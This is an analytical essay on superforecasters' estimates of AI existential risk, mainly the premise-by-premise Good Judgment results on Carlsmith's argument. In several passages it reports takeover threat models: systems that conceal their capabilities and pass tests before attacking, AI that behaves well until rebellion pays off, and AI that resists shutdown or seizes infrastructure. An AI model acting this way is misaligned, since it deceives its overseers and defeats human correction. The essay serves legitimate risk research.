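| AGI by 2070 (survey) | 13% | 20% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 (survey) | 3.8% | 15% |
| A year of growth above 15% by 2100 (survey) | 3% | 5% |

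The question about Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of AI, depends on his judgement. Peter McCluskey (2023), a superforecaster in the tournament, explains in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that if Bostrom never gave a clear verdict, a panel of experts would guess what he would say. McCluskey thought this was close to a good question but wondered how it would resolve if an AI catastrophe killed all the relevant experts.

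Linear interpolation between the superforecasters' forecasts for 2050 and 2100 gives about 42% for 2070, three times their answer in the survey. Different definitions explain some of the gap. Bostrom could affirm AGI on the day a laboratory demonstrated it, even if the system cost more to run than the workers it could replace. The survey's AGI has to be cheap and able to replace human labour completely, or have equally profound effects. A forecaster could reasonably expect the demonstration decades before the economic change.

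The four tests of advanced AI are easier still. A single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to identify it as an AI, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The median superforecaster expected this by 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120.

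But definitions can't explain everything, because some of the answers contradict each other. In the same survey, superforecasters gave a 3% chance of growth above 15% by 2100 and a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070, though both questions described the same growth and the second allowed thirty fewer years. The AI specialists were even less consistent, giving 5% and 15%. Perhaps the name "transformative AI" led people to think about AI and forget how much growth the definition required. About 38% of superforecasters also agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only 26% had given it at least a 50% chance of arising by 2070.

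The survey had other weaknesses. It offered no rewards for accuracy, and participants answered without discussing the questions. ChatGPT came out while the survey was running. Around 30 superforecasters had answered the Bostrom question, whereas 78 answered the survey, so the two medians come from different groups of people.

In the separate Good Judgment elicitation, superforecasters put AGI by 2070 at 40%, much closer to the figure implied by the Bostrom question than to 13%. If the tournament's superforecasters really believed the probability was around 42%, doubt about timelines would account for only 14% of the log distance between 0.225% and certainty. If they believed it was 13%, that doubt would account for 33%. In either case, most of their confidence in survival comes from something other than doubt about timelines.

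The researcher Ajeya Cotra built a model that estimates when developers will be able to afford the computing power to train a transformative system. Hadshar reports that, with the superforecasters' predictions about computing as inputs, the model gives a probability of about 35% by 2070 and 61% by 2100. The model keeps Cotra's assumptions about how much computing power such a system needs, so these figures aren't the superforecasters' own view. Still, 35% is nine times the 3.8% they gave when asked directly. Many of them must have doubted either that this much computing power would be enough, or that the resulting AI would make the world economy grow so fast.

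Not all skilled forecasters had such long timelines. In January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050, though it defined AGI by a difficult Turing test, without any economic condition. When the tournament closed, the median dates on the forecasting site Metaculus were 2028 for a weak version of AGI and 2040 for a strong one. Within the tournament, four months of discussion had brought the superforecasters closer together, shrinking the spread of their forecasts by 38% on the four tests and by 42% on the Bostrom question.

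### The arguments in the team rationales

The rationales are less precise than the survey, but they cover steps that it left out. They came from teams of superforecasters and experts, who usually attributed an argument to "optimists" or to members with lower forecasts. So the rationales show which doubts people had, but not how common each was among superforecasters.

Many of the doubts were about Timelines. Members of several teams didn't believe that making existing models larger would produce AGI, and one team expected it to need "at least one and probably a few paradigm-shifts". Others worried about a shortage of training data, because most human behaviour has never been digitised. Driverless cars were a discouraging precedent, since the first 90% of the problem had taken about 10% of the work. Several teams pointed out that enthusiasts such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil had wrongly predicted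 rapid progress before. One team thought that hackers and hostile governments would hold AI back by attacking it, for instance by corrupting its training data.

The replies on this step relied on recent results. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, could do simple sums although nobody had programmed it to, and a DeepMind system called Gato could already handle many kinds of task. One participant thought most researchers ten years earlier would have considered the language and image systems that existed by 2022 very unlikely.

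Fewer of the low forecasters' arguments concerned Alignment Difficulty. Some said that AI safety was a growing field and that people tend to underestimate defences when they have no past cases to consider. Others imagined systems with built-in fail-safes, or AIs that would keep each other in check. Some doubted that AI would have any ill intent, which Carlsmith's argument doesn't require. On the other side, one team cited a Hypermind forecasting contest in which participants had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. The team called this an isolated data point.

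Carlsmith's Incentives premise, that people will strongly want to build such systems, got almost no opposition. Hadshar lists arguments about incentives, but they concern the AI's reasons for harming people, such as preventing its own shutdown. Teams that discussed developers' motives mostly treated them as a source of danger. One rationale included the complaint that people, companies and nations would pursue short-term profit at the expense of future generations.

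The low forecasters were more confident about deployment, expecting people to keep AI away from nuclear weapons and other critical systems because the danger would be obvious. One participant argued that giving AI control of nuclear weapons would not be useful, because delays in nuclear warfare make faster decisions pointless. Their opponents replied that armed forces were already seeking faster ways to respond to a suspected attack, and that people hand over responsibility whenever it is convenient. One team imagined a military computer virus that passes its tests, conceals how much it has improved, and then launches an attack without its makers' knowledge.

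The argument about nuclear weapons is good, but it covers only one route to catastrophe. A system that could gain power by hacking or persuasion wouldn't need anyone to give it the launch codes.

The rationales also cite regulation as a reason for optimism. It could affect deployment, by preventing companies from releasing dangerous systems, or correction, if laws were passed after a serious accident. The optimists in one team expected controls to develop "if/when AI become a risk", which sounds more like correction, but their opponents didn't think regulation was possible. Another participant hoped that the countries where most AGI researchers want to live would pass laws steering them towards safer work, which would have an effect even before deployment.

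One team argued that people could use force to stop an AI that wanted to kill everyone. The AI would first need factories, mines and a supply of computer chips, and people would attack these while it was still acquiring them. It would also have to defeat military powers including the United States, Russia, China and India. Another team thought that AI might help defenders as much as attackers, for instance by speeding up vaccine development. A third doubted that intelligence would be enough to make a deadly new pathogen, because this would also take a lot of laboratory work.

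These arguments assume a fairly weak AI. Participants with higher forecasts imagined one that had redesigned itself many times and invented technologies nobody had thought of. They also pointed out that humanity would have to stop every such attempt, while one careless developer might be enough to cause a disaster.

### The people who would be hard to kill

One team described the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people as "perhaps the most common argument against AI extinction". Another team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and around ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples. Even an AI with the standard example of a harmful goal, turning all available matter into paperclips, would be unlikely to search every jungle village for raw material. One rationale compared these people to raccoons, which an AGI would have no reason to exterminate because they would pose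 no threat.

One reply to this was that an AI might kill people in remote places without looking for them, for example by removing oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding, or by cooling the planet to help its computers run.

This argument is about extinction and does not rule out disempowerment. If humans survive as raccoons do, because they are too weak to matter, Carlsmith's fifth premise has come true. Another forecaster with a low estimate thought AIs were more likely to control people than destroy them, because people could be a useful resource. That is a reason to give a low answer to the XPT's question about extinction, but AI control of people is the disaster Carlsmith's argument describes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers a 2023 follow-up that did ask about outcomes other than extinction.

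This argument seems to explain part of the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk. On a log scale, the drop from their probability of catastrophe by 2100 to their 0.38% probability of extinction is about 31% of the distance from certainty to 0.38%. But the argument explains little of their disagreement with the specialists, who also thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe.

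The rationales give no such measure for the other steps. Counting the arguments under each premise wouldn't provide one, because each team was supposed to summarise whatever its members had said. An idea that one person had mentioned could appear beside one that had persuaded almost everybody. One rationale included the possibility that we live in a simulation whose creators won't let us build AGI. A strong conviction, such as that governments always regain control in the end, might take up only one sentence and still account for most of a low forecast.

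Hadshar says the core arguments were about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way to cause a catastrophe. She lists misalignment and human control among the other important arguments. This is weak evidence that alignment was not the sceptics' main concern, but it depends on her reading of the rationales, and people may have written most about what was easiest to explain.

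### McCluskey's account of the disagreement

McCluskey, a participant, thought the debates left "large disagreements about whether AI will have a big impact this century", and he guessed that about half of this came from disagreement over how powerful AI would become. His guess was about AI's impact in general, so capability may not explain half of the gap on extinction. He was also on one side of the argument and dealt with only a small fraction of the participants.

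Many superforecasters, in his experience, suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He found this understandable, because anyone who followed AI through headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggerated promises, with success always about 30 years away. The sceptics also remembered that the internet had done less for economic growth than its enthusiasts had predicted.

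McCluskey thought AI was underhyped by then. He had the impression that the most general AI systems had gone from matching under 1% of human thinking to about 10% within a decade, but he couldn't support this with solid evidence. He concluded that much of the argument was over whether good results showed growing general intelligence or just skill at narrow tasks. His main success was with someone who found it very mysterious how an AI could understand cause and effect. He pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who had developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the problem began to look solvable.

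McCluskey found few questions that divided the worried and the sceptical participants and were likely to be answered this decade. The most promising one was about the cost of the computing used in the largest AI experiment by 2030, and even there the sceptics forecast $100 million and the worried participants $156 million. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found that superforecasters and experts were similarly accurate overall, which is therefore only weak evidence about who was right on AI's eventual power.

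McCluskey's figure of a half and the survey's figure of a fifth are compatible because they measure different things. The survey asked people to assume AI that could replace human workers. Forecasters could accept that and still disagree about whether such systems would improve so far beyond human ability that nobody could stop them. McCluskey wished the debates had focused on such questions, particularly when an unaligned AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability.

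## The Good Judgment elicitation: premise-by-premise results

In a project separate from the tournament, Good Judgment asked superforecasters how likely each of Carlsmith's six premises was. The premises include that AI would be hard to align and that people would fail to stop it if it sought power, neither of which the tournament asked about. The superforecasters' final medians were higher than Carlsmith's own probabilities on the first three premises, including the one about alignment, and much lower on the last three.

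### How the project ran

The project began in 2022 at the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund thought a few difficult judgements about AI could change how it spent hundreds of millions of dollars. That September, it announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that changed its mind. A panel of superforecasters chosen by Good Judgment would serve as a check on the fund's own judges. The fund acknowledged that superforecasters had proved themselves only on shorter-term events, but valued them as "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people".

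FTX soon went bankrupt, and Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) paid for the review of Carlsmith's report instead, through a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment. Open Philanthropy was Carlsmith's employer. Good Judgment's forecasters estimated a lower risk than he had.

Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them with expertise in AI, first reviewed the report alone. Good Judgment collected these reviews in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out. It then put the questions on a platform where the superforecasters could work as a team, challenge one another and revise their answers, and twelve more people joined them. In spring 2023 it reopened the questions for a last round of updates. The final medians use each participant's latest forecast. Good Judgment dates them to 6 April 2023, while Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential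 risk?”* (2023) dates them to May.

Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* describes superforecasting as a team-based process that relies on aggregation. By that standard, the final medians are better evidence of what superforecasters think than the solo reviews are. However, people who have talked to each other for months are no longer independent. The team rounds mattered a good deal, since the median for Disempowerment was 13.5% among the solo reviewers and 5% at the end.

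The project had fewer participants than the XPT, but they had more reason to think hard about this risk because they reviewed one long report about AI instead of answering 59 questions. They could also see Carlsmith's probabilities. Anchoring would have pulled their answers towards his, so it is unlikely to explain the large differences on the later premises.

### The final medians

Carlsmith's column contains his original numbers from 2021, not his later and higher estimate.

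| Premise | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' running product | Carlsmith's running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 80% | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 72% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 58% | 40% | 41.8% | 20.8% |
| High-Impact Failures | 25% | 65% | 10.4% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 40% | 0.52% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 95% | 0.21% | 5.1% |
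| Overall estimate | 1% | 5% | | |

The superforecasters' medians for the first three premises imply a 41.8% chance that people will be able to afford to build APS systems, will strongly want to build them, and will find them much harder to make safe than to make attractive. Carlsmith's numbers imply a 20.8% chance, so up to this point the superforecasters appear about twice as worried.

The superforecasters' counts then fall below Carlsmith's. Deployed systems do a trillion dollars of damage in 104 of their futures and 135 of his, which are still fairly close. But nearly all of humanity permanently loses power in only 5 of theirs, compared with 54 of his.

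As a group, the superforecasters accepted more of the technical argument than its author did, although some individuals strongly doubted the early premises. These medians do not fit the popular explanation that superforecasters gave low estimates because they had not grasped how hard alignment might be, or the idea that they thought advanced AI was science fiction. They could still have been wrong about what would follow.

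The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% is about five times the 0.21% product of their median estimates for the six premises. The log shares calculated below divide that product among the premises, so they do not account for the higher overall estimate.

### Which premises account for the gap with Carlsmith

Carlsmith's product is 24.6 times the superforecasters'. To divide that ratio among the premises, we divide his answer to each one by theirs.

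The superforecasters' estimates are higher than Carlsmith's on the first three premises, by factors of 1.23, 1.125 and 1.45, which multiply to 2.01. Carlsmith's are higher on the last three, by factors of 2.6, 8 and 2.375, which multiply to 49.4. The product of his six estimates is therefore 24.6 times theirs (49.4 ÷ 2.01). In doublings (logarithms to base 2), the total gap is 4.62, and each premise contributes as follows.

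| Premise | Carlsmith's answer ÷ superforecasters' | In doublings | Log share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 0.81 | −0.30 | −6% |
| Incentives | 0.89 | −0.17 | −4% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 0.69 | −0.54 | −12% |
| High-Impact Failures | 2.6 | 1.38 | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 8 | 3.00 | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 2.375 | 1.25 | 27% |
| All six | 24.6 | 4.62 | 100% |

Disempowerment alone accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the superforecasters and Carlsmith. The two technical steps, Timelines and Alignment Difficulty, together have a share of −18% because the superforecasters' combined probability for them was higher than Carlsmith's. If the superforecasters had adopted his numbers for these two steps, the product of their six estimates would have fallen from 0.21% to 0.12%, widening the gap.

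The exact shares depend on a median of 5%, a round number that people might choose without much thought. Disempowerment would account for 55% of the gap if the true figure were 10%, and 71% if it were 2.5%, so it would be the largest contributor in either case. The shares from the XPT survey were much more sensitive to rounding.

Carlsmith drew the line between the fourth and fifth premises at a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He says there is a very big difference between that and humanity losing all power, so much of the distance from a bad accident to a permanent takeover falls under the fifth premise, Disempowerment. With a threshold of a hundred trillion dollars, fewer futures would have passed the fourth premise, but those that did would have been closer to a takeover, and some of the doubt would have moved from the fifth premise to the fourth.

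Merging the two premises avoids this problem. The superforecasters gave a 1.25% chance (25% × 5%) that hard-to-align systems would lead to permanent disempowerment by 2070, while Carlsmith gave 26%. The merged step accounts for 95% of the gap, wherever the line between the two premises is drawn.

### What correction would have to achieve

Carlsmith gives arguments on both sides of the Disempowerment premise that help show what separates an estimate of 5% from one of 40%. He finds it plausible that AI systems will steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale, and that humans will still contain each failure. He adds that people have sometimes shown more restraint with a technology than its usefulness would suggest. Accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. He thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted more nuclear-armed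 countries and more use of nuclear weapons than the world has seen. He also cites human cloning, which he thinks people have avoided mainly for ethical reasons.

These are real precedents, but none of the technologies was trying to spread. Carlsmith's main worry about correction is that AI research might become automated, so that capabilities rise too fast for anyone to learn from the early failures. Also, if a safe system costs more or does less than a risky one, people using safe AI to defend themselves will be at a disadvantage against the systems they are trying to stop. And some misaligned systems may behave well for years after deployment because open rebellion isn't yet worth the risk of discovery. A trillion dollars of damage from other systems could make it worth the risk.

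A general record of good forecasting seems unlikely to settle this. The superforecasters' past questions included many about alarming situations that fizzled out, and a forecaster who learned to expect that would usually have done well. That lesson applies here only if misaligned AI resembles those situations, which is the point in dispute.

The premise also favours a low answer because it requires nearly everyone to lose power permanently. Suppose a system makes so many copies of itself that people can't remove them without shutting down the internet, and governments decide to live with it. Carlsmith discusses compromises of this kind, in which humans share power with misaligned systems without losing it entirely. He calls such a situation dire and doubts that it would be stable, but it would not by itself count as disempowerment.

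The deadline also matters because if the first APS systems appeared in 2065, they would have five years to cause a trillion dollars of damage and then take over. A forecaster could answer 5% because they trusted governments to regain control, because they thought the systems would be too weak, or because they expected the struggle to still be going on in 2070. The median doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

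### Why the superforecasters' own product is low

Comparing the superforecasters with Carlsmith shows where they differ from one person who took the risk seriously. To explain why their product is as low as 0.21%, we compare it with 100% instead.

Getting from 100% to 0.21% takes about 8.9 halvings. The 5% estimate for Disempowerment accounts for 4.3 of them, or 49% of the total, and the 25% estimate for High-Impact Failures accounts for exactly two, or 22%. Catastrophe accounts for 15% of the total and Incentives for only 2%. The remaining 12% comes from the two technical steps, with 9 points from Alignment Difficulty and less than 4 from Timelines.

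| Steps | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, without the value step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical (Timelines and Alignment Difficulty) | 12% | 45% | 15% |
| Incentives and deployment (Incentives and High-Impact Failures) | 24% | 22% | 28% |
| Correction (Disempowerment) | 49% | 31% | 57% |
| Value (Catastrophe) | 15% | 2% | |

Carlsmith's estimate is low mainly because he doubts the technical steps, whereas the superforecasters' is low mainly because of the later ones. The same news could therefore change his estimate a lot and theirs hardly at all. If the superforecasters became certain that APS systems would arrive by 2070 and be hard to align, and changed nothing else, the product of their six probabilities would rise only to 0.45%. If they instead became certain that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to permanent disempowerment, it would rise to 4.2%, close to Carlsmith's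 5.1%.

In practice, people would probably change several answers at once. Strong evidence that alignment is nearly impossible should also make someone less confident that damaged institutions could fix the problem, since they would have no safe system to replace the dangerous one. So 12% is the direct contribution of technical doubt, and its indirect effects could be larger.

High-Impact Failures mixes several kinds of doubt and could go in a different row, but the main result would be the same. Counting all of it as technical would raise the technical share to 35%, still well below Disempowerment's 49%, while counting all of it as correction would raise the correction share to 71%.

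The incentives premise was almost irrelevant. This matches the tournament's rationales, in which hardly anyone doubted that people would want to build such systems. If confidence about incentives kept the superforecasters' estimate low, it must have been confidence that the people in charge would avoid or respond to disasters, which the later premises cover.

### The result without the value step

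The superforecasters' median of 40% for Catastrophe seems odd at first. The question assumes that AI systems have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity against its will, yet the median forecaster thought this was less likely than not to be an existential catastrophe.

Someone could coherently give that answer because they expect all sufficiently intelligent systems to converge on good objectives, or expect the AIs to be conscious and happy, or to share enough of our values to create a worthwhile future. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe allows for this, because he counts any new kinds of moral agent as part of "humanity". Carlsmith thinks convergence on what is morally right is a poor basis for optimism. He argues that a program built to lose at chess would not start to see winning as right as it became more intelligent. He takes the other possibilities more seriously,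 and says that sharing power with AI systems might eventually be right for humanity, provided that humanity chooses it. He also admits that he hadn't thought very much about his 95%.

Definitions could also explain some of the difference. Someone who roughly equates existential catastrophe with extinction would give a low probability of catastrophe in a world where humans are alive but powerless, without being at all optimistic about that world. Carlsmith notes that people who disagree about his premises may be interpreting them differently, and he considers the probability of permanent disempowerment by 2070 less ambiguous. That is a good reason to repeat the calculation with only the first five premises.

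The superforecasters' product is then 0.52% and Carlsmith's is 5.4%, so the ratio between them drops from 24.6 to 10.4. Disempowerment accounts for 89% of this smaller gap and High-Impact Failures for 41%. Alignment Difficulty contributes −16%, Timelines −9% and Incentives −5%. Disempowerment's share of the superforecasters' own product rises from 49% to 57%, while the technical steps' share rises only from 12% to 15%.

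The value step therefore makes the superforecasters look about two and a half times as sceptical of AI as they were. The remaining tenfold disagreement is about events, nearly all of it about what happens after someone has built a dangerous system.

### The supplementary forecasts

In a second part of the project, the superforecasters answered four questions that did not use Carlsmith's premises. Their medians were:

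| Question | Median |
|---|---|
| AGI exists by 1 January 2043 | 12% |
| AGI exists by 1 January 2070 | 40% |
| AGI exists by 1 January 2100 | 60% |
| If AGI exists by 2070, humanity goes extinct or has its future potential drastically curtailed by 2200 because it lost control of AGI | 6% |

The questions closely follow those in the Future Fund's prize competition. The fund defined AGI much as the XPT's survey did, as AI that fully replaces human labour or causes a comparable transformation, and set the price of the AI's work at $25 an hour or less. AI that caused human extinction would also count as AGI, even if economic growth never showed up in the statistics.

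The AGI definition sets a much higher bar than the APS definition, which only requires a system to beat the best humans at some tasks that confer power. The superforecasters could therefore give 80% to APS systems by 2070 and only 40% to AGI by the same date without contradicting themselves. Carlsmith accepts that the two answers are compatible, but isn't sure that the definitions differ enough to justify such a large gap. If every world with AGI also has APS systems, these forecasts imply that half of the futures that satisfy his Timelines premise contain no AGI by 2070.

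The fund's published probabilities were those of Nick Beckstead, who wrote the announcement. He gave AGI a 20% chance by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters also gave AGI a 60% chance by 2100, but Beckstead's estimate of the risk afterwards was 2.5 times their median of 6%. The comparison with Carlsmith showed the same pattern. The fund had offered $500,000 for any analysis that moved its 15% down to 7%, so the superforecasters' median was low enough to have mattered to a large funder.

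But 6% is also high compared with the superforecasters' other answers. Their overall estimate of 1% by 2070, divided by their 80% for Timelines, implies a risk of 1.25% if APS systems become feasible. The 6% is almost five times that, but it answers a question that runs to 2200, 130 years later, assumes more capable AI, and includes any loss of control, whether or not all six premises hold. We therefore can't tell from it how much difference the later deadline makes on its own. In the XPT survey, though, superforecasters tripled their estimate when only the deadline changed. Many superforecasters in both projects probably thought the danger would develop slowly.

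Multiplying 40% by 6% gives a 2.4% probability that AGI arrives by 2070 and a loss of control ruins humanity's prospects by 2200. AGI arriving after 2070 could only add to this figure. The superforecasters' estimate of existential risk from AI in the same project is therefore 0.2%, 1% or more than 2%, depending on the question and the method.

Superforecasters' AGI timelines appear to have shortened since the elicitation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median superforecaster gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it came, expected it in 2047. These figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047, compared with the earlier 12% by 2043. The new definition of AGI is easier to meet. It requires AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical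 occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour, and most members of the survey panel have to agree that such AI exists. But the difference in definitions probably doesn't explain all of such a large change.

Shorter timelines alone would change the Good Judgment product only slightly, because the superforecasters already gave Timelines 80%. Raising that to 100% would lift the product from 0.21% to 0.26%. Earlier arrival could have more effect through Disempowerment, because it would leave more time before 2070 for things to go wrong.

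### Carlsmith's response

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not changed his mind much, and he wasn't sure how far to defer to their numbers alone on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He also said he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did. He compared himself to the experts in the XPT who had argued with superforecasters and still disagreed with them.

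Carlsmith changed his estimate for the sake of consistency, since if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower numbers should make him less worried. How much less depends on what he expected beforehand. Suppose he had put the risk at 10%, had thought it 80% likely that the superforecasters would come in below him, and would have gone up to 14% if they hadn't. He should then drop to 9% if they did, because 80% of 9% plus 20% of 14% is 10%. A small update is therefore reasonable if he expected the lower numbers. Carlsmith made no forecast in advance, but he thinks he would have considered lower numbers more likely.

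The elicitation, together with other outside evidence, made him somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning. Financial markets and academic economists did not seem to expect explosive growth from AI either.

The weakest part of his response is his point that the superforecasters' arguments were unpersuasive, as he partly concedes. He notes that much of the skill in forecasting may lie in how much weight to give each consideration, which is difficult to put into a written review. Two people can list the same reasons for and against a takeover, and one can still be reliably better at turning the list into a probability. If superforecasters have this advantage, their reviews would look ordinary even when their probabilities were accurate. Whether the advantage extends to events decades away is unknown, so his caution about long-range questions is a better reason for not moving his estimate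 further.

Carlsmith's estimate remained higher than the superforecasters'. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025), he explains his decision to join Anthropic and gives a double-digit probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future.

He was especially reluctant to defer on the Catastrophe premise, which he regards as substantially a matter of philosophy and ethics. His reluctance is fair, because a good record of forecasting elections and wars is no evidence that someone can judge the value of a future that AI systems control. But even if he had kept his own 95% on this premise, the sixth, accepting the superforecasters' medians on the first five would have reduced his estimate to about 0.5%, a tenth of what he published in 2021.

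## Individual answers: twenty-one superforecasters and twelve other reviewers

Judging by the Good Judgment medians, Disempowerment appears to be the main source of doubt, but medians may not show that there are several kinds of sceptic. The individual answers from the 21 superforecasters' solo reviews are public, as are those from twelve other reviewers, mostly philosophers and AI researchers, whom Open Philanthropy had asked for comments.

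### The premise each superforecaster doubted most

The table's labels distinguish superforecasters with expertise in AI from the rest. Each figure is a percentage, conditional on the premises to its left.

| Superforecaster | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Expert 1 | 80 | 90 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Tie: Disempowerment, Catastrophe |
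| AI Expert 2 | 10 | 100 | 60 | 1 | 0 | 5 | Disempowerment |
| AI Expert 3 | 90 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 70 | 98 | High-Impact Failures |
| AI Expert 4 | 67.5 | 72 | 70 | 7 | 5 | 6 | Disempowerment |
| AI Expert 5 | 70 | 30 | 40 | 80 | 12 | 20 | Disempowerment |
| AI Expert 6 | 9 | 95 | 50 | 2 | 50 | 95 | High-Impact Failures |
| AI Expert 7 | 80 | 95 | 80 | 20 | 33 | 20 | Tie: High-Impact Failures, Catastrophe |
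| AI Expert 8 | 35 | 100 | 100 | 0.001 | 1 | 50 | High-Impact Failures |
| AI Expert 9 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 40 | 15 | 10 | Catastrophe |
| AI Expert 10 | 91.5 | 89 | 49 | 0.054 | 29 | 78 | High-Impact Failures |
| Non-expert 1 | 60 | 95 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 98 | Disempowerment |
| Non-expert 2 | 5 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 40 | 95 | Timelines |
| Non-expert 3 | 60 | 70 | 5 | 60 | 1 | 95 | Disempowerment |
| Non-expert 4 | 60 | 70 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 50 | Alignment Difficulty |
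| Non-expert 5 | 90 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 4 | 100 | Disempowerment |
| Non-expert 6 | 85 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 99 | Disempowerment |
| Non-expert 7 | 20 | 90 | 40 | 35 | 20 | 99 | Tie: Timelines, Disempowerment |
| Non-expert 8 | 15 | 20 | No answer | 5 | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5, or 5 | Ambiguous |
| Non-expert 9 | 90 | 99 | 50 | 15 | 1 | 75 | Disempowerment |
| Non-expert 10 | 90 | 82 | 10 | 3 | 0.5 | 20 | Disempowerment |
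| Non-expert 11 | 35 | 85 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 99 | Disempowerment |

Ten people gave their lowest probability to Disempowerment, four to High-Impact Failures, and one each to Timelines, Alignment Difficulty and Catastrophe. Three people had ties for lowest, and nobody doubted Incentives most. Non-expert 8 skipped one premise and was so vague about others that Carlsmith had to interpret the written review. If this person meant 5% for Catastrophe, their lowest answer was also Disempowerment, which raises its count to eleven.

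This count slightly understates technical doubt, because Carlsmith's argument divides it between two premises. Non-expert 11 gave 35% for Timelines and 20% for Alignment Difficulty, which multiply to 7%. Neither answer is as low as this person's 10% for Disempowerment, but together they lowered the estimate more.

Multiplying the answers within each kind of step gives a fairer comparison. Correction is still the most common main doubt, lowering the estimate most for nine of the 21 superforecasters. Incentives and deployment lower it most for five, the technical steps for four, and the value step for one. AI Expert 1 is tied between correction and value, and Non-expert 8 remains ambiguous.

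All five superforecasters whose main doubt was about incentives and deployment were AI experts, and all four whose main doubt was technical were non-experts. The AI experts had a higher median than the non-experts for Alignment Difficulty (65% compared with 40%), but a lower one for High-Impact Failures, which concerns whether deployed systems would do a trillion dollars of damage (13.5% compared with 40%). Their medians for Disempowerment were almost the same, at 13.5% and 15%. (These medians leave out Non-expert 8 where that person gave no usable number.) With groups this small, a few different people could have changed the pattern.

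The AI experts and non-experts differed most on Catastrophe, the last question, where the experts' median was 20% and the non-experts' was 96.5%. Some of the experts may have misread the question as asking about the overall risk. AI Experts 4 and 9 answered 6% and 10%, similar to their overall risk estimates of 5% and 15%.

The medians also make the typical superforecaster look less sceptical than they were. Multiplying the six first-round medians gives 0.89%, but multiplying each person's own answers gives a median product of 0.14%. Fifteen of the 21 gave at least one premise a probability of 10% or less, but those premises differed from person to person, so no median fell that low.

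### Different routes to a low estimate

Non-expert 2 comes closest to being sceptical only because they don't expect the technology. They gave Timelines 5%, and their six answers multiply to 0.12%. If they became certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and changed nothing else, their product would rise to 2.4%, almost half of Carlsmith's. A few years of rapid AI progress should therefore make this forecaster much more worried.

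The same progress should hardly change the estimate of Non-expert 9, who already gave Timelines 90% and Alignment Difficulty 50%. This person's product is 0.05%, and raising both of those answers to 100% would only increase it to 0.11%. The product is low mostly because they gave Disempowerment 1%. Raising that answer alone to 100% would increase the product to 5%, about the same as Carlsmith's.

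AI Expert 8 gave 100% to both Incentives and Alignment Difficulty, then 0.001% to High-Impact Failures. Taken literally, this means that in 100,000 futures where dangerous systems are feasible, wanted and much easier to build than safe ones, only one has a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. The forecaster declined to publish the review, so the reasoning is unknown. Perhaps they thought that if safe systems were certain to be so much harder to build, developers would know this and deploy nothing. That could justify a low number, but 0.001% almost rules out a careless company or a system that passes its tests and misbehaves later. No forecaster's record could show that they are reliable about probabilities this small.

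AI Expert 9's first five answers multiply to a 4.1% chance that humanity permanently loses power by 2070, not far below Carlsmith's 5.4%. The product falls to 0.4% only because of the 10% answer for Catastrophe, a premise the expert may have misread. Non-expert 6 gave 100% to both Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures and was more worried than Carlsmith, with a product of 16%.

### From the first round to the final medians

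The superforecasters' medians rose on the first three premises and fell on the last three between the solo reviews and the final update. The last column below gives each premise's log share of the fall in the product.

| Premise | First round | Final | Share of the fall in the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 67.5% | 80% | −12% |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% | −4% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 50% | 58% | −10% |
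| High-Impact Failures | 30% | 25% | 13% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% | 69% |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% | 45% |

The product of the superforecasters' medians fell from 0.89% in the first round to 0.21% at the end. Carlsmith's product was about six times theirs in the first round and 25 times theirs at the end. On a log scale, most of the final gap existed before the team stage, but that stage widened it considerably. However, the median of the superforecasters' direct estimates of the overall risk rose from 0.3% to 1%.

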